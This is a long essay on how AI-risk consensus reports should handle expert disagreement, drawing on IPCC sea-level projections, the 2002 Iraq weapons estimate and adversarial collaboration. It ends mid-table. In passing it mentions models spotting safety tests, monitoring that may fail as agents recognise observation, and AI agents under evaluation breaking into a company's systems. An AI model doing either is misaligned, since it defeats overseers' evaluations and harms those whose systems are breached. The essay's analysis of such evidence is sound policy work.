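# How consensus reports on AI risk should represent expert disagreement

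## What consensus reports on AI risk are, and what their authors disagree about

In a consensus report, a group of experts jointly states what is known about a question and publishes the answer in the group's name. Governments have relied on such reports about climate change for decades, and since 2024 they have also had them about the risks of advanced AI. The reader is often an official who wants to know what the experts think before making a decision, such as whether companies must pass safety tests before they release a model. But the experts disagree on some of the most important questions about AI, so the writers have to decide how to handle that disagreement in each sentence of a single text written on behalf of dozens of people.

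### Who commissions, writes and reviews the reports

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest of these documents. Governments agreed to support it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In a UK government press release, Michelle Donelan, then the technology minister, is quoted as saying she commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce it. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 and was written by a team of just over 30. Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition. A consolidated draft then went to a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior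 researchers, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products are a large part of the report's subject. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate and kept full discretion over the text.

The United Nations has its own assessment body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which regularly reviews existing research for decision-makers, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two from any one country or employer. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. According to the Inquirer, the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates,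 and the United States objected to the body and to how the UN chose its members. The panel produced a preliminary report within about three months of its first meeting, with drafting help from UN University staff, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

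Multi-author research agendas have a narrower purpose, which is to list what researchers should work on. The best-known international one is the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference that Singapore hosted in 2025. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI site, over 100 experts from 11 countries were behind it. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of the new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Oskar Galeev. They started from research proposals in the International AI Safety Report and similar documents, sent the draft to a steering committee of 14 and to all conference participants, and revised it over several rounds. The reviewers and the contributors are largely the same people.

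A report's endorsement rule sets out what its named contributors commit to, and it is usually looser than a reader would guess. Members of the UN Panel affirm broad agreement with their report, but the Panel does not expect them to endorse every point. The International AI Safety Report goes further, with a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, including the chair. A list of 100 names therefore shows who took part, but not that each person endorses every finding.

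The three groups also overlap, so an official should not count agreement among their documents as three independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper has been in the writing group for all three versions of the International AI Safety Report, and Sören Mindermann was scientific lead for the first two. Two of the 2026 edition's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are on the UN Panel.

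### Gathering evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus

People use the word "consensus" for several kinds of work. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes three. Researchers generate evidence when they run an experiment, test a model or study how people use it. Others synthesise evidence by collecting what exists, judging which of it to trust, and putting it into a form policymakers can use. Consensus formation is a further step, in which experts meet, argue and find out which claims they can agree on. Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He thinks a process counts as scientific consensus formation only if it is open to the field's scientists and free of outside coercion.

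Bommasani, who has written for every version of the International AI Safety Report, considers it the best synthesis available and wants it to stay a synthesis. Producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. The report can record existing agreement, but it has no procedure for producing more. He thought nobody had such a procedure for AI policy, and he proposed that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, build one from working groups, surveys and public debates.

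He wrote before the UN Panel had taken shape, but the Panel mostly does not fill the gap. The General Assembly asked it to synthesise and analyse existing research, in a resolution that mentions neither consensus nor disagreement. The Panel describes its own mandate as documenting both, which is still synthesis, though more candid. Its members deliberated over a three-day meeting and more than 60 video calls, but they settled what 40 people could publish together by July, not what the field believes. The Singapore process comes closer to consensus formation, since its organisers showed participants a draft and revised it towards points of broad agreement. Its subject is easier, though, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that better measurements would be worth having.

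In a synthesis, disagreement among experts is a finding, so writers who leave it out misreport the evidence. Participants in consensus formation try to work through their disagreements, and may resolve some of them. Writers go wrong when they expect a synthesis to produce consensus, and so see every disagreement left in the text as a failure.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements are about what is already true, whether or not anyone has measured it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. As Bommasani notes, experts broadly agree that they should assess the "marginal" risk, meaning the harm that publication makes possible beyond what people could do anyway. They disagree about how large that risk is now. A good study could narrow this dispute, and Casper and Mindermann ask for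 more "uplift studies", in which researchers measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's performance.

Forecasts are harder because the disputed events have not happened yet. According to Bengio's 2024 interim report, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. By July 2026 the UN Panel was describing recent progress as rapid and in some areas accelerating, so the slowdown had not arrived. The longer-term course is still open, and Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030.

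Experts can also agree on every measurement and disagree about what counts as evidence. An executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some researchers defend thresholds of this sort, others reject computation as a poor proxy for risk, and a third group would use it only alongside closer proxies. They can all agree on how much computation a given model took and still disagree about this. The problem is sharper for safety tests because models have become better at telling a test from real use. If a model behaves well in a test, one expert is reassured and another suspects that the model detected the test, and more results of the same type will not resolve their disagreement.

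Finally, some disagreements are about values or definitions. Loss of control, in its strict sense, is a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN Panel's brief of September 2026, which the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises, defines it more widely, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal on their own) broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. People stopped the incident, so it was not a loss of control under the strict definition, but under the wider one it arguably was while it lasted. Two experts could therefore agree on every detail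 and still give a minister opposite answers about whether control was lost. Disputes over values can also persist when experts agree on the facts, because no experiment will show how much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves against harms that are already happening.

Real disputes usually combine several questions. The answer to "How serious is the risk of loss of control?" depends on what present systems do, what future ones will do, whether laboratory tests are good evidence about either, and what the words mean. Until report writers separate these questions, they can't know whether experts disagree about the science or are using words differently.

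### Why disagreement about AI risk is so wide

Experts disagree in every field, but those who study AI risk have unusually little to bring them to agreement. The UN Panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, how much it helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether existing governance instruments work.

A small calculation with invented figures shows what thin evidence does. One expert starts out giving some claim about AI danger a probability of 1%, and another gives it 50%. A study comes out with a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each expert should triple the odds. The first moves from 1% to about 3% and the second from 50% to 75%. Both have read the same study and reasoned correctly, and they are nowhere near agreement. If the evidence had been a thousand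 times as likely under the claim, they would have ended at about 91% and 99.9%, and hardly anyone would care where they had started. (This also assumes that they agree on how telling the result is, which, as with the safety tests, they may not.)

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Work on the first full International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published the next month, OpenAI shared results from its model o3, and Bengio added a note saying o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

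Experts disagree more about harm years ahead because forecasting it means combining several forecasts. Bengio's interim report attributes many of the differences over risk to different expectations about how fast capabilities will advance, what steps society will take, and how well those steps will work. Suppose one expert puts the chance of dangerous capabilities within some period at 30%, the chance that society takes the right precautions at 90%, and the chance that the precautions work at 90%. The risk of harm is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 6%. A colleague who puts all three at 60% gets 0.6 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or about 38%. The second estimate is more than six times the first, even though neither expert holds an extreme view on any single step.

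The outcome may not show who was right either. If governments act on a warning and no disaster follows, those who gave the warning and those who dismissed it can both claim they were right. Meanwhile, the official has to decide before the disagreement is settled. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

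### One finding, written three ways

Suppose that 20 authors have to write a finding on whether the methods developers now use to monitor AI agents will still work on the most capable agents in 2030. Twelve expect the methods to fail, five expect them to hold, and three think the evidence supports neither view. They could write:

> Monitoring the most capable AI agents will remain an important challenge through 2030.

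All 20 can sign that, and it is true. It is also a case of unreported disagreement: disagreement among the authors or in the field that the text omits, or covers with wording all sides can accept. An official who reads it has no way of knowing that there was a split. Alternatively, the authors could write:

> Current monitoring methods may become insufficient for the most capable AI agents by 2030.

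This is hedged consensus, an agreed statement that the writers have weakened with a word such as "may", "could" or "likely" so that everyone can sign it. It does at least raise the possibility of failure. The twelve will think it an understatement, and the five can take "may" to mean a remote chance. Or the authors could set the split out:

Twelve of the 20 authors expect current monitoring methods to fail on the most capable agents by 2030, because agents are getting better at recognising when someone is watching. Five expect the methods to keep working, because developers can limit what an agent has access to even if it knows someone is watching. Three consider present tests too unrealistic to support either view.

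That is documented disagreement: the text states the positions, the reasons for them and, where possible, how many experts hold each.

If all 20 authors thought monitoring had about a 50% chance of failing, "may" would be a fair, if vague, report of what they believed. But the same sentence would also fit a group in which ten put the chance of failure at 10% and ten at 90%, since the average is still 50%. Each half of the divided group has reasons that the other half has heard and not accepted, and an official deciding whether to rely on monitoring would want to know those reasons. Hedged consensus becomes unreported disagreement when it hides a division like this, and readers can't tell from the wording alone whether it does. To document the split, the authors first have to find out what each of them expects, and why.

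## Deciding whether to seek agreement: what assessment bodies have paid for hiding or showing dissent

A panel has to decide early how hard to push its members towards agreement and, separately, what to publish if they still disagree. It can work towards agreement for months and then publish any remaining disagreement, or it can decide at the start to publish only what everyone accepts. Two older cases, one about sea level and one about Iraq's weapons, show what can happen when reports leave caveats and dissents out of the part that people read.

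### The sea-level range that lost its caveat

In February 2007 the IPCC released a summary for policymakers of its latest review of climate science. In one table, it projected that the sea would be 18 to 59 cm higher in the 2090s than in 1980–1999, across six scenarios for future emissions.

The heading above the figures was "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation to the Paris meeting that discussed the text, explained the heading on the blog RealClimate (2007). Ice sheets lose ice when their surface melts faster than snow replaces it, and models could estimate that loss. They also lose ice by sliding into the sea. Glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, and no model could properly reproduce this acceleration. The IPCC therefore assumed that the ice would keep flowing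 at its 1993–2003 rate for the rest of the century. For the warmest scenario, its central estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warming water, 12 cm from glaciers elsewhere, minus 3 cm from the surface of the ice sheets (it expected extra snow on Antarctica to outweigh the melting in Greenland) and 3 cm from ice flow. These add up to 40 cm, and the top of the uncertainty range for that scenario was 59 cm.

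The authors did explain what they had left out in the text accompanying the table. If ice flow increased in step with temperature, they wrote, the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm. They added that "larger values cannot be excluded", but they knew too little to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

Many readers noticed the number but not the explanation. Climate and Capitalism's *How High Will the Waters Rise?* (2007) quotes Canada's National Post, which called 59 cm the "absolute worst case" one day after the release and concluded that the IPCC had toned down its earlier warnings. Other articles reported a cut from 88 cm, the top figure in the IPCC's 2001 report. But only the 2001 figure included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice. A footnote in the summary acknowledged that the two reports would have had similar ranges if they had treated uncertainty in the same way. Scientists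 had become less sure about ice flow since 2001, but the IPCC moved that uncertainty from the table to the text, so the printed range got narrower and journalists reported it as good news.

Rahmstorf thought a rise of more than a metre was possible. His rough estimates added 20 cm for ice flow and 15 cm for the hottest temperature projections, which the sea-level table did not cover, raising the top of the range from 59 cm to 94 cm. The German delegation had proposed removing ice flow from the table altogether, so that readers could see what the range covered. Nobody supported the idea, and one reason the IPCC authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The Germans also failed to get the models' track record into the summary. For 1961–2003 the models gave a rise of 1.2 mm a year, while the measured rise was 1.8 mm.

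A small change of wording might have prevented most of the confusion. *A new view on sea level rise* (Rahmstorf, 2010) described the same projection as 18 to 59 cm "plus an unspecified amount" from the ice sheets. A journalist could still leave out the ice sheets when quoting that wording, but would have to do so deliberately.

### Was the search for consensus to blame?

In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues used the sea-level case to criticise how the IPCC worked. Michael Oppenheimer had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports. He and his colleagues argued that a body that emphasises consensus will concentrate on expected outcomes and express them as numbers. Policymakers then anchor on those numbers, starting from them and adjusting too little for anything else they learn. Such a body leaves out more extreme possibilities because experts dispute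 them, although these would do the most damage. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought consensus had done its job by establishing that the science was credible, and that governments now needed to see the full range of uncertainty.

Their other main example, in the extracts that Grist published, was the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss from the chemistry of gases. Most researchers discounted heterogeneous reactions, and almost no model included them. Then in 1985 researchers reported the hole over Antarctica, which these reactions turned out to explain. Some scientists had worried about them, but the assessments had played down that concern. The models had agreed partly because nearly all of them left out these reactions. To guard against this, Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted shorter reports on particular risks, written by smaller groups and "perhaps even by competing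 teams of experts".

In January 2008, Susan Solomon, Alley and colleagues replied with a letter in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, accusing the critics of several misleading statements. They argued that the summary did contain the caveat, in words. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues agreed that it did but said this was not enough: "Numbers are powerful, grabbing the readers' attention, whereas qualifications are often ignored."

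Susan Solomon and her co-authors were right that nobody who read the whole passage could have thought 59 cm was the maximum. But the critics were right about how people then used the range, which matters more for a document written to inform decisions. Their evidence was fairly thin, though. They could point to newspapers and to public figures such as Bjørn Lomborg. *Climate Scientist Questions Consensus Process* (Peck, 2007) quotes Oppenheimer as saying that Lomborg was citing the range to argue that sea-level rise was no big deal. A count of the coastal planners who had designed for 59 cm would have been more telling.

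Oppenheimer later returned to the case with two colleagues who study how scientists work. For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), they interviewed people involved and went through IPCC documents to find out what had happened to the projections for the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m. In 2001 the IPCC's authors had agreed that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100 and had given a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it could disintegrate after that. In 2007 the IPCC gave no projection for it.

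New observations did the most to undermine the agreement reached in 2001, because they showed that parts of the ice sheet were already losing ice relatively fast. The IPCC had also brought in new writing teams and changed the structure of the report, which weakened the agreement further. According to the long extracts that Curry published from *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, the people interviewed never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

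This fits poorly with the simplest version of the 2007 criticism, that a drive for agreement pushes scientists into understating a risk. The team that made the ice projections seems to have followed a different rule, which was to print no number unless its members agreed on one. Other IPCC scientists did not follow that rule. Those who assessed climate sensitivity (how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide) published the full spread of estimates, although it was wide. Another working group gave a range for what the ice sheets might add to sea level in the long run and stated how confident it was. So the IPCC's procedures did not force anyone to leave the ice out. O'Reilly and her co-authors think the team may have been right not to force a consensus, but could have published the competing numbers and said that its members disagreed.

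The climate scientist Judith Curry adds that the 2001 report was overconfident, and that the 2007 authors should have explained openly why they knew less than they had thought. Waiting for agreement would not have worked, since ten years later Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections*, still found projections beyond 2050 ambiguous because they depended heavily on how ice shelves and ice cliffs break up.

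### The dissents that vanished from the Iraq estimate

The sea-level caveat was at least in the same document as the number. In the Iraq case there were two documents, and the public could read only the one with fewer caveats.

In October 2002, with Congress about to vote on war, the US intelligence agencies finished a secret National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative type of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The same month, the Director of Central Intelligence published a white paper with almost the same main conclusions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents.

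| Subject | Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical weapons stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy | Most agencies link them to a nuclear programme; the Department of Energy thinks they probably are not part of it | "Most intelligence specialists" link them to a nuclear programme; "some" think they are probably for conventional weapons |
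| Small unmanned aircraft | Probably for spreading biological agents; in a footnote, Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for spreading biological agents; no footnote |
| Where Iraq might use biological agents | Not mentioned in this judgement | "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The white paper's "most" and "some" gave readers no way to find out how the agencies were split or which had the most expertise. Four agencies thought the tubes were for a nuclear programme, but two of them mainly collect intelligence and do not analyse it from all sources. The agencies that did such analysis were split two against two, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency opposing the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau. In both disputes the dissenters were the people who knew the subject best, since the government's nuclear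 experts worked at the Department of Energy and Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for the technical analysis of unmanned aircraft.

The officials had ordinary reasons for most of this. The officer in charge of the white paper told his staff to avoid "we" because he did not know which part of the government would publish it. He called the change stylistic, and he thought the heading "key judgments" made it obvious that what followed was judgement. A 1998 white paper on the same subject hardly used "we" either, but it included "probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". Officials left out the names of the disagreeing agencies for security reasons. If Iraq had learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could have used that as a cover story. Nobody could explain the phrase about the US homeland, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions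 Were Made to CIA Document*, neither the director nor the official who oversaw the estimate knew who had added it.

Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, found it significant that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". The added phrase about the homeland is hard to explain innocently. The other changes don't imply an intent to mislead, since deleting a caveat can only make a claim sound firmer. Lost caveats therefore don't favour one political side. They made the danger look smaller in the sea-level case and larger in the Iraq case.

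The secret version contained the dissents, but that did not make it sound. Kerr (2004) reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that it had numerous qualifiers, yet the committee still found that its central judgements were overstated or went beyond the evidence. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A panel that records dissent can catch only the errors that a member has noticed. It also has to record the dissent where people will see it. A State Department analyst told the committee that many readers look only at the key judgements, which in this estimate did not properly reflect the text behind them.

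### What it costs to show dissent

It's harder to find evidence of the harm done by printing disagreement than of the harm done by hiding it. An investigator can identify a deleted caveat by comparing two texts, but may have nothing to compare when a government ignores a report because the experts seemed divided. The harm is still real, and people who run panels are right to worry about it.

One risk of showing dissent is that opponents of action will use it. Denying that experts agree is a common way to undercut their advice, and a report full of recorded disagreements gives opponents something to quote. Oppenheimer told Peck that he fully expected sceptics to exploit a franker IPCC, but he accepted the risk because he thought that by 2007 the climate issue was mature enough to survive it. His reply leaves open whether such frankness would have been wise in 1990, when the IPCC published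 its first assessment. Oppenheimer and his co-authors credit that assessment with helping to start the negotiations for the UN climate treaty, and the second one with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. Reports that dwelt on disputes might not have done either. *Consensus and Dissent in Science* (2022), a symposium abstract from the Philosophy of Science Association, describes how scientists today feel they must present a united front against misinformation, and how they mask disagreements and value judgements in doing so.

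Readers with strong views can also accept a careful report's evidence and ignore its caution. In June 2002 the CIA produced a paper on links between Iraq and al-Qaida. The office that wrote it was deliberately looking for connections, while a second office was more sceptical, and the CIA mentioned the difference in an opening note. An intelligence analyst on loan to the Pentagon's policy staff thought the evidence was excellent and that the CIA had wrongly played it down. She advised that "CIA's interpretation ought to be ignored", and the head of the policy office passed her critique to the Secretary of Defense. The hedging did not restrain these readers, but leaving it out would hardly have helped, because the CIA would then have been asserting what they already wanted to believe.

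False balance is a more serious problem for the writer, because the writer causes it. The philosopher Dellsén uses the figure that about 97% of climate scientists accept that human activities are partly responsible for recent warming. A report that gave one paragraph to them and one to the other 3% would mislead readers more than a report that left the 3% out. A writer can avoid this by stating the proportions instead of writing "some experts disagree", which could mean one in thirty or nearly half, but only if somebody has counted.

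Recording dissent properly also takes time. A joint intelligence estimate normally takes four to six months, with several meetings and, as a Department of Energy analyst put it, "a little bit of blood on the floor". The agencies wrote the Iraq estimate in weeks, though the committee did not think more time would have fixed its basic flaws. One State Department analyst disagreed with the judgement about unmanned aircraft but never joined the Air Force's footnote, which he blamed on the speed of the process. So a hurried panel will record fewer dissents than its members hold, and a reader may mistake the short list for agreement. The UN Panel also had a tight deadline for its preliminary report on AI.

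Finally, a divided panel may lose authority. The philosopher John Beatty, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*, examined why a committee might hide its divisions. One reason is that a single voice is better for the public, as it supposedly is for children whose parents disagree about how to raise them. Another is that experts who argue openly risk their status as experts. Both reasons may be common, even though the first is condescending and the second is self-serving.

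### Should a panel aim for consensus at all?

Deciding whether to seek agreement is hard partly because people value it for two different reasons, which Fuerstein (2014) separates in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*. Sometimes agreement is useful in itself, as when drivers agree on which side of the road to use and it hardly matters which they choose. Agreement among scientists is useful as a sign that the evidence convinced people who were free to reject it, but it no longer shows this if they weakened their claims in order to agree. Fuerstein compares consensus to falling asleep, which people manage only by not trying too hard. On his view, a panel that has to tell a government what is true should aim at getting the answer right, and agreement may follow.

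Dellsén argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with some dissent is often stronger evidence than unanimity. An example with invented figures makes this plausible. In the example, a panel of 20 experts faces a yes-or-no question, on which each of them, judging alone, would be right 70% of the time. A reader starts with no idea of the answer and sees a one in ten chance that the members all just follow the chair, who is also right 70% of the time. If the panel reports a unanimous answer, the reader should conclude that the members almost certainly followed the chair, because 20 people judging separately would all agree less than once in a thousand times. Their answer then deserves about 70% confidence, the same as one expert's opinion. If the panel had reported a vote of 14 to 6, the reader would know that the members had not all followed the chair, and could be about 99.9% confident in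 the majority's answer.

Real experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so 99.9% is far too high. The argument also works only for hard questions. If each expert were right 99% of the time, all 20 would agree in about four cases out of five, and their agreement wouldn't be suspicious. Whether today's methods for monitoring AI agents will still work in 2030 is a hard question, so an official should question how a panel reached a unanimous answer to it.

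Members of a group sometimes agree on a text without agreeing on its content. *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, a paper on the philosophy of consensus, sets out Margaret Gilbert's account of this. Members "jointly accept" a claim when they openly agree to let it stand as the group's position. Some may not believe it, but they should then be careful about contradicting it in public. The claim can also have very little content. The biochemist Peter Mitchell published a table that showed his colleagues converging on his theory, chemiosmosis. Researchers who later studied the episode found that even strong opponents of the theory could endorse the shared version because it had so little content.

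In 2010, Beatty and Alfred Moore proposed a better target, which is for members to agree that the discussion was good enough to let a position stand, even if they don't all agree that it is true. The minority then has no reason to hide its dissent. If its members say that the group heard them out, treated them as equals and still did not persuade them, a reader learns that the position survived a real challenge. *Explicating different ways of consensus making* objects that this asks a lot of a minority, which may have no intention of giving in, and that sometimes no position convinces even half the group. A panel that splits 12 to 5 to 3 could use Beatty and Moore's method, but one that splits 8 to 7 to 5 would do better to let all three positions stand and agree only on a fair description of them.

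The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that consensus deserves its special status. Her *Consensus in Science* (2001) points out that science has often made progress without it. She has also studied the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, in which a panel of outsiders heard the evidence on a disputed treatment and issued a statement. She concluded that researchers generally agreed before the conference began, and that the conference served to publicize their agreement. Her critics reply that she examined only two of more than 150 conferences. They add that an American conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening, which is odd if each was only announcing what researchers already thought, though differences in budgets or values might explain it. If she is even partly right, timing matters a great deal. A panel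 that meets after researchers have agreed can announce their consensus, but AI panels are meeting before researchers agree on the most severe risks, so they can only negotiate a consensus among their own members.

### Does AI policy need more consensus?

Bommasani thinks AI researchers should seek agreement because laws already depend on expert agreement that does not exist. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", but experts have not agreed on which tests qualify. He wants NeurIPS, a research conference, to lead the work, beginning with which evaluations are valid, reliable and affordable, and what should determine which models a law covers, given the dispute over computation thresholds. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people from across the field in 2024, which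 he thinks gives it a better claim to represent AI researchers than a summit or an appointed committee.

He expects some to object that AI researchers disagree too much to reach consensus, and answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached it only through sustained effort. He adds that researchers who can't agree on an answer may still agree on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty.

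This argument is convincing for the choice of tests. That choice is partly like the drivers', since companies and regulators gain from a single standard even if it isn't the best one. Experts who think a test is weak can say so in the same document, and the standard will still be usable.

The argument is weaker for severe risks, as Bommasani partly concedes. He cites the 2007 criticism of the IPCC, accepts that seeking consensus can exclude or downplay extreme possibilities, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. This is a serious problem for the proposal, and he doesn't say what to do about it. If NeurIPS published firm statements about tests but only a very mild statement, or none, about loss of control, an official could easily conclude that experts weren't worried about it. People drew a similar conclusion from the 2007 sea-level table.

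He also warns that parallel efforts can hinder consensus by splitting the field, whereas Oppenheimer and his co-authors suggested competing teams. Which advice is better depends on the question. Two rival standards for testing models would be a nuisance, but a second team that starts from different assumptions is worth the trouble if all the experts might be overlooking the same thing, as most ozone researchers did.

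A consensus may also take too long to form. The IPCC has produced six full assessments since 1988, and a consensus about AI that took five years would describe models no longer in use. The people agreeing may also have conflicts of interest. NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and many of its attendees come from industry. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this. Perhaps they can, but a sceptical official would want to see whether academics and company staff had given the same answers.

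The surveys and debates he proposes would help with that, especially since he wants NeurIPS to survey researchers before and after the conference. Even without a consensus, officials would learn how divided the field was and whether the arguments had changed anyone's mind.

### When each choice costs more

A disagreement matters to an official if it could change the decision. Suppose extra precautions against the failure of AI monitoring cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 units if the monitoring failed. They are worth taking when the chance of failure is above 10%. If the experts' estimates run from 20% to 90%, the experts disagree widely, but every estimate supports the precautions, so the writers lose little by putting the details in an appendix. If the estimates run from 2% to 40%, the decision depends on which experts are right, and an official who reads only that monitoring "may"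 fail doesn't have the information needed to make it.

A public report has many readers with different stakes. A disagreement that doesn't affect a regulator's decision may determine a hospital's or an insurer's, so writers can seldom be sure that leaving out a large disagreement is harmless.

Hiding dissent does the most harm when the dispute is about the worst outcomes, as with the ice sheets, or when the dissenters are the specialists, as with the aluminium tubes. It also does more harm when other people will shorten the text, because they will keep the number and cut the paragraph that explains it. A panel that knows this will happen should put the disagreement in the same sentence or table as the finding.

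Showing dissent does the most harm when very few experts hold the dissenting view and have little evidence for it, especially while organised opponents are still contesting the basic science. It also does more harm when people need a single standard to work together. In a few cases, publishing the details is dangerous, as the intelligence officials feared with Iraq's cover story. A panel on biological weapons might have to report that its members disagree about how much AI helps an attacker without saying which step they disagree about.

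Most of the large disputes about AI risk are of the first kind. They concern severe outcomes, have specialists on both sides, and involve estimates far enough apart to change what a government should do. A panel can still try to settle them, as long as it does not make agreement a condition for publishing anything.

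## Finding out what the disagreement is about: adversarial collaboration

A panel willing to publish its disagreements still has to work out what they are about. Adversarial collaboration, a method used by psychologists, helps with this. People with opposing views design a test or inquiry and report the result together. This helps show how much of a dispute is about facts, how much is about words, and what evidence would change anyone's mind, though it rarely leads one side to admit defeat.

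### How the procedure works

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) includes a useful set of instructions for adversarial collaboration. Kahneman had drafted a protocol, and the three psychologists revised it after going through the process themselves. They thought the method was new, but corrected this in an *Erratum* (2001) after Edwin Locke told them he had done something similar earlier with Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about a question in goal setting.

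The process starts when a researcher who is tempted to attack someone's work invites that person to do joint research instead. Each side then states the other's case in terms the other accepts. The 2001 instructions don't include this step, but later projects use it. It takes very little effort and can expose disputes that are only about words, such as one between two experts who define loss of control differently.

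Next, the two sides agree on a test. Each says in advance which results would change its mind, at least a little, and how it would interpret a result it did not expect. An arbiter whom both sides trust records these predictions to prevent later disputes about what each side said. The arbiter also settles arguments about the design and keeps control of the data. If one side refuses to go on, the arbiter may publish with the other side and explain what happened.

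Mellers and colleagues advise everyone to accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive. People who dislike a result usually think of a reason why the test was unfair, and sometimes they are right, so each side may propose one more study. Both sides and the arbiter then publish together. The arbiter can write up the results and the agreed conclusions, and if the sides still differ, each writes its own discussion, with the length fixed in advance.

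A panel writing a report seldom has time for experiments, but it can do the other steps of an adversarial collaboration. The invented panel split 12 to 5 to 3 over whether today's methods for monitoring AI agents will still work in 2030. If the twelve pessimists and the five optimists restate each other's arguments, they may find that they agree about how well agents can tell that someone is watching, and disagree only about whether limiting an agent's access is enough. Researchers could test that second question in a laboratory. If no result would change either group's estimate, the dispute must be about something else, and the panel should keep looking for it.

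### A dispute about bank tellers

The 2001 project concerned a well-known puzzle. Amos Tversky and Kahneman had told people about Linda, who is 31, outspoken, very bright and concerned about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. Kahneman thought people made it because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller.

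Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording was partly to blame. "We invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that every guest was both, so some people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as including everyone in either group. He also thought that the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 fitted each description and used a clearer phrase, either "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" or "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman agreed that the mistake would disappear with "who are", but predicted that it would persist with "and are". Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

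The table gives the average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda. A different group of people judged each description.

| Description | One other item on the form | No other items | Five other items, and people rank them all first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| The "and are" version | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| The "who are" version | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

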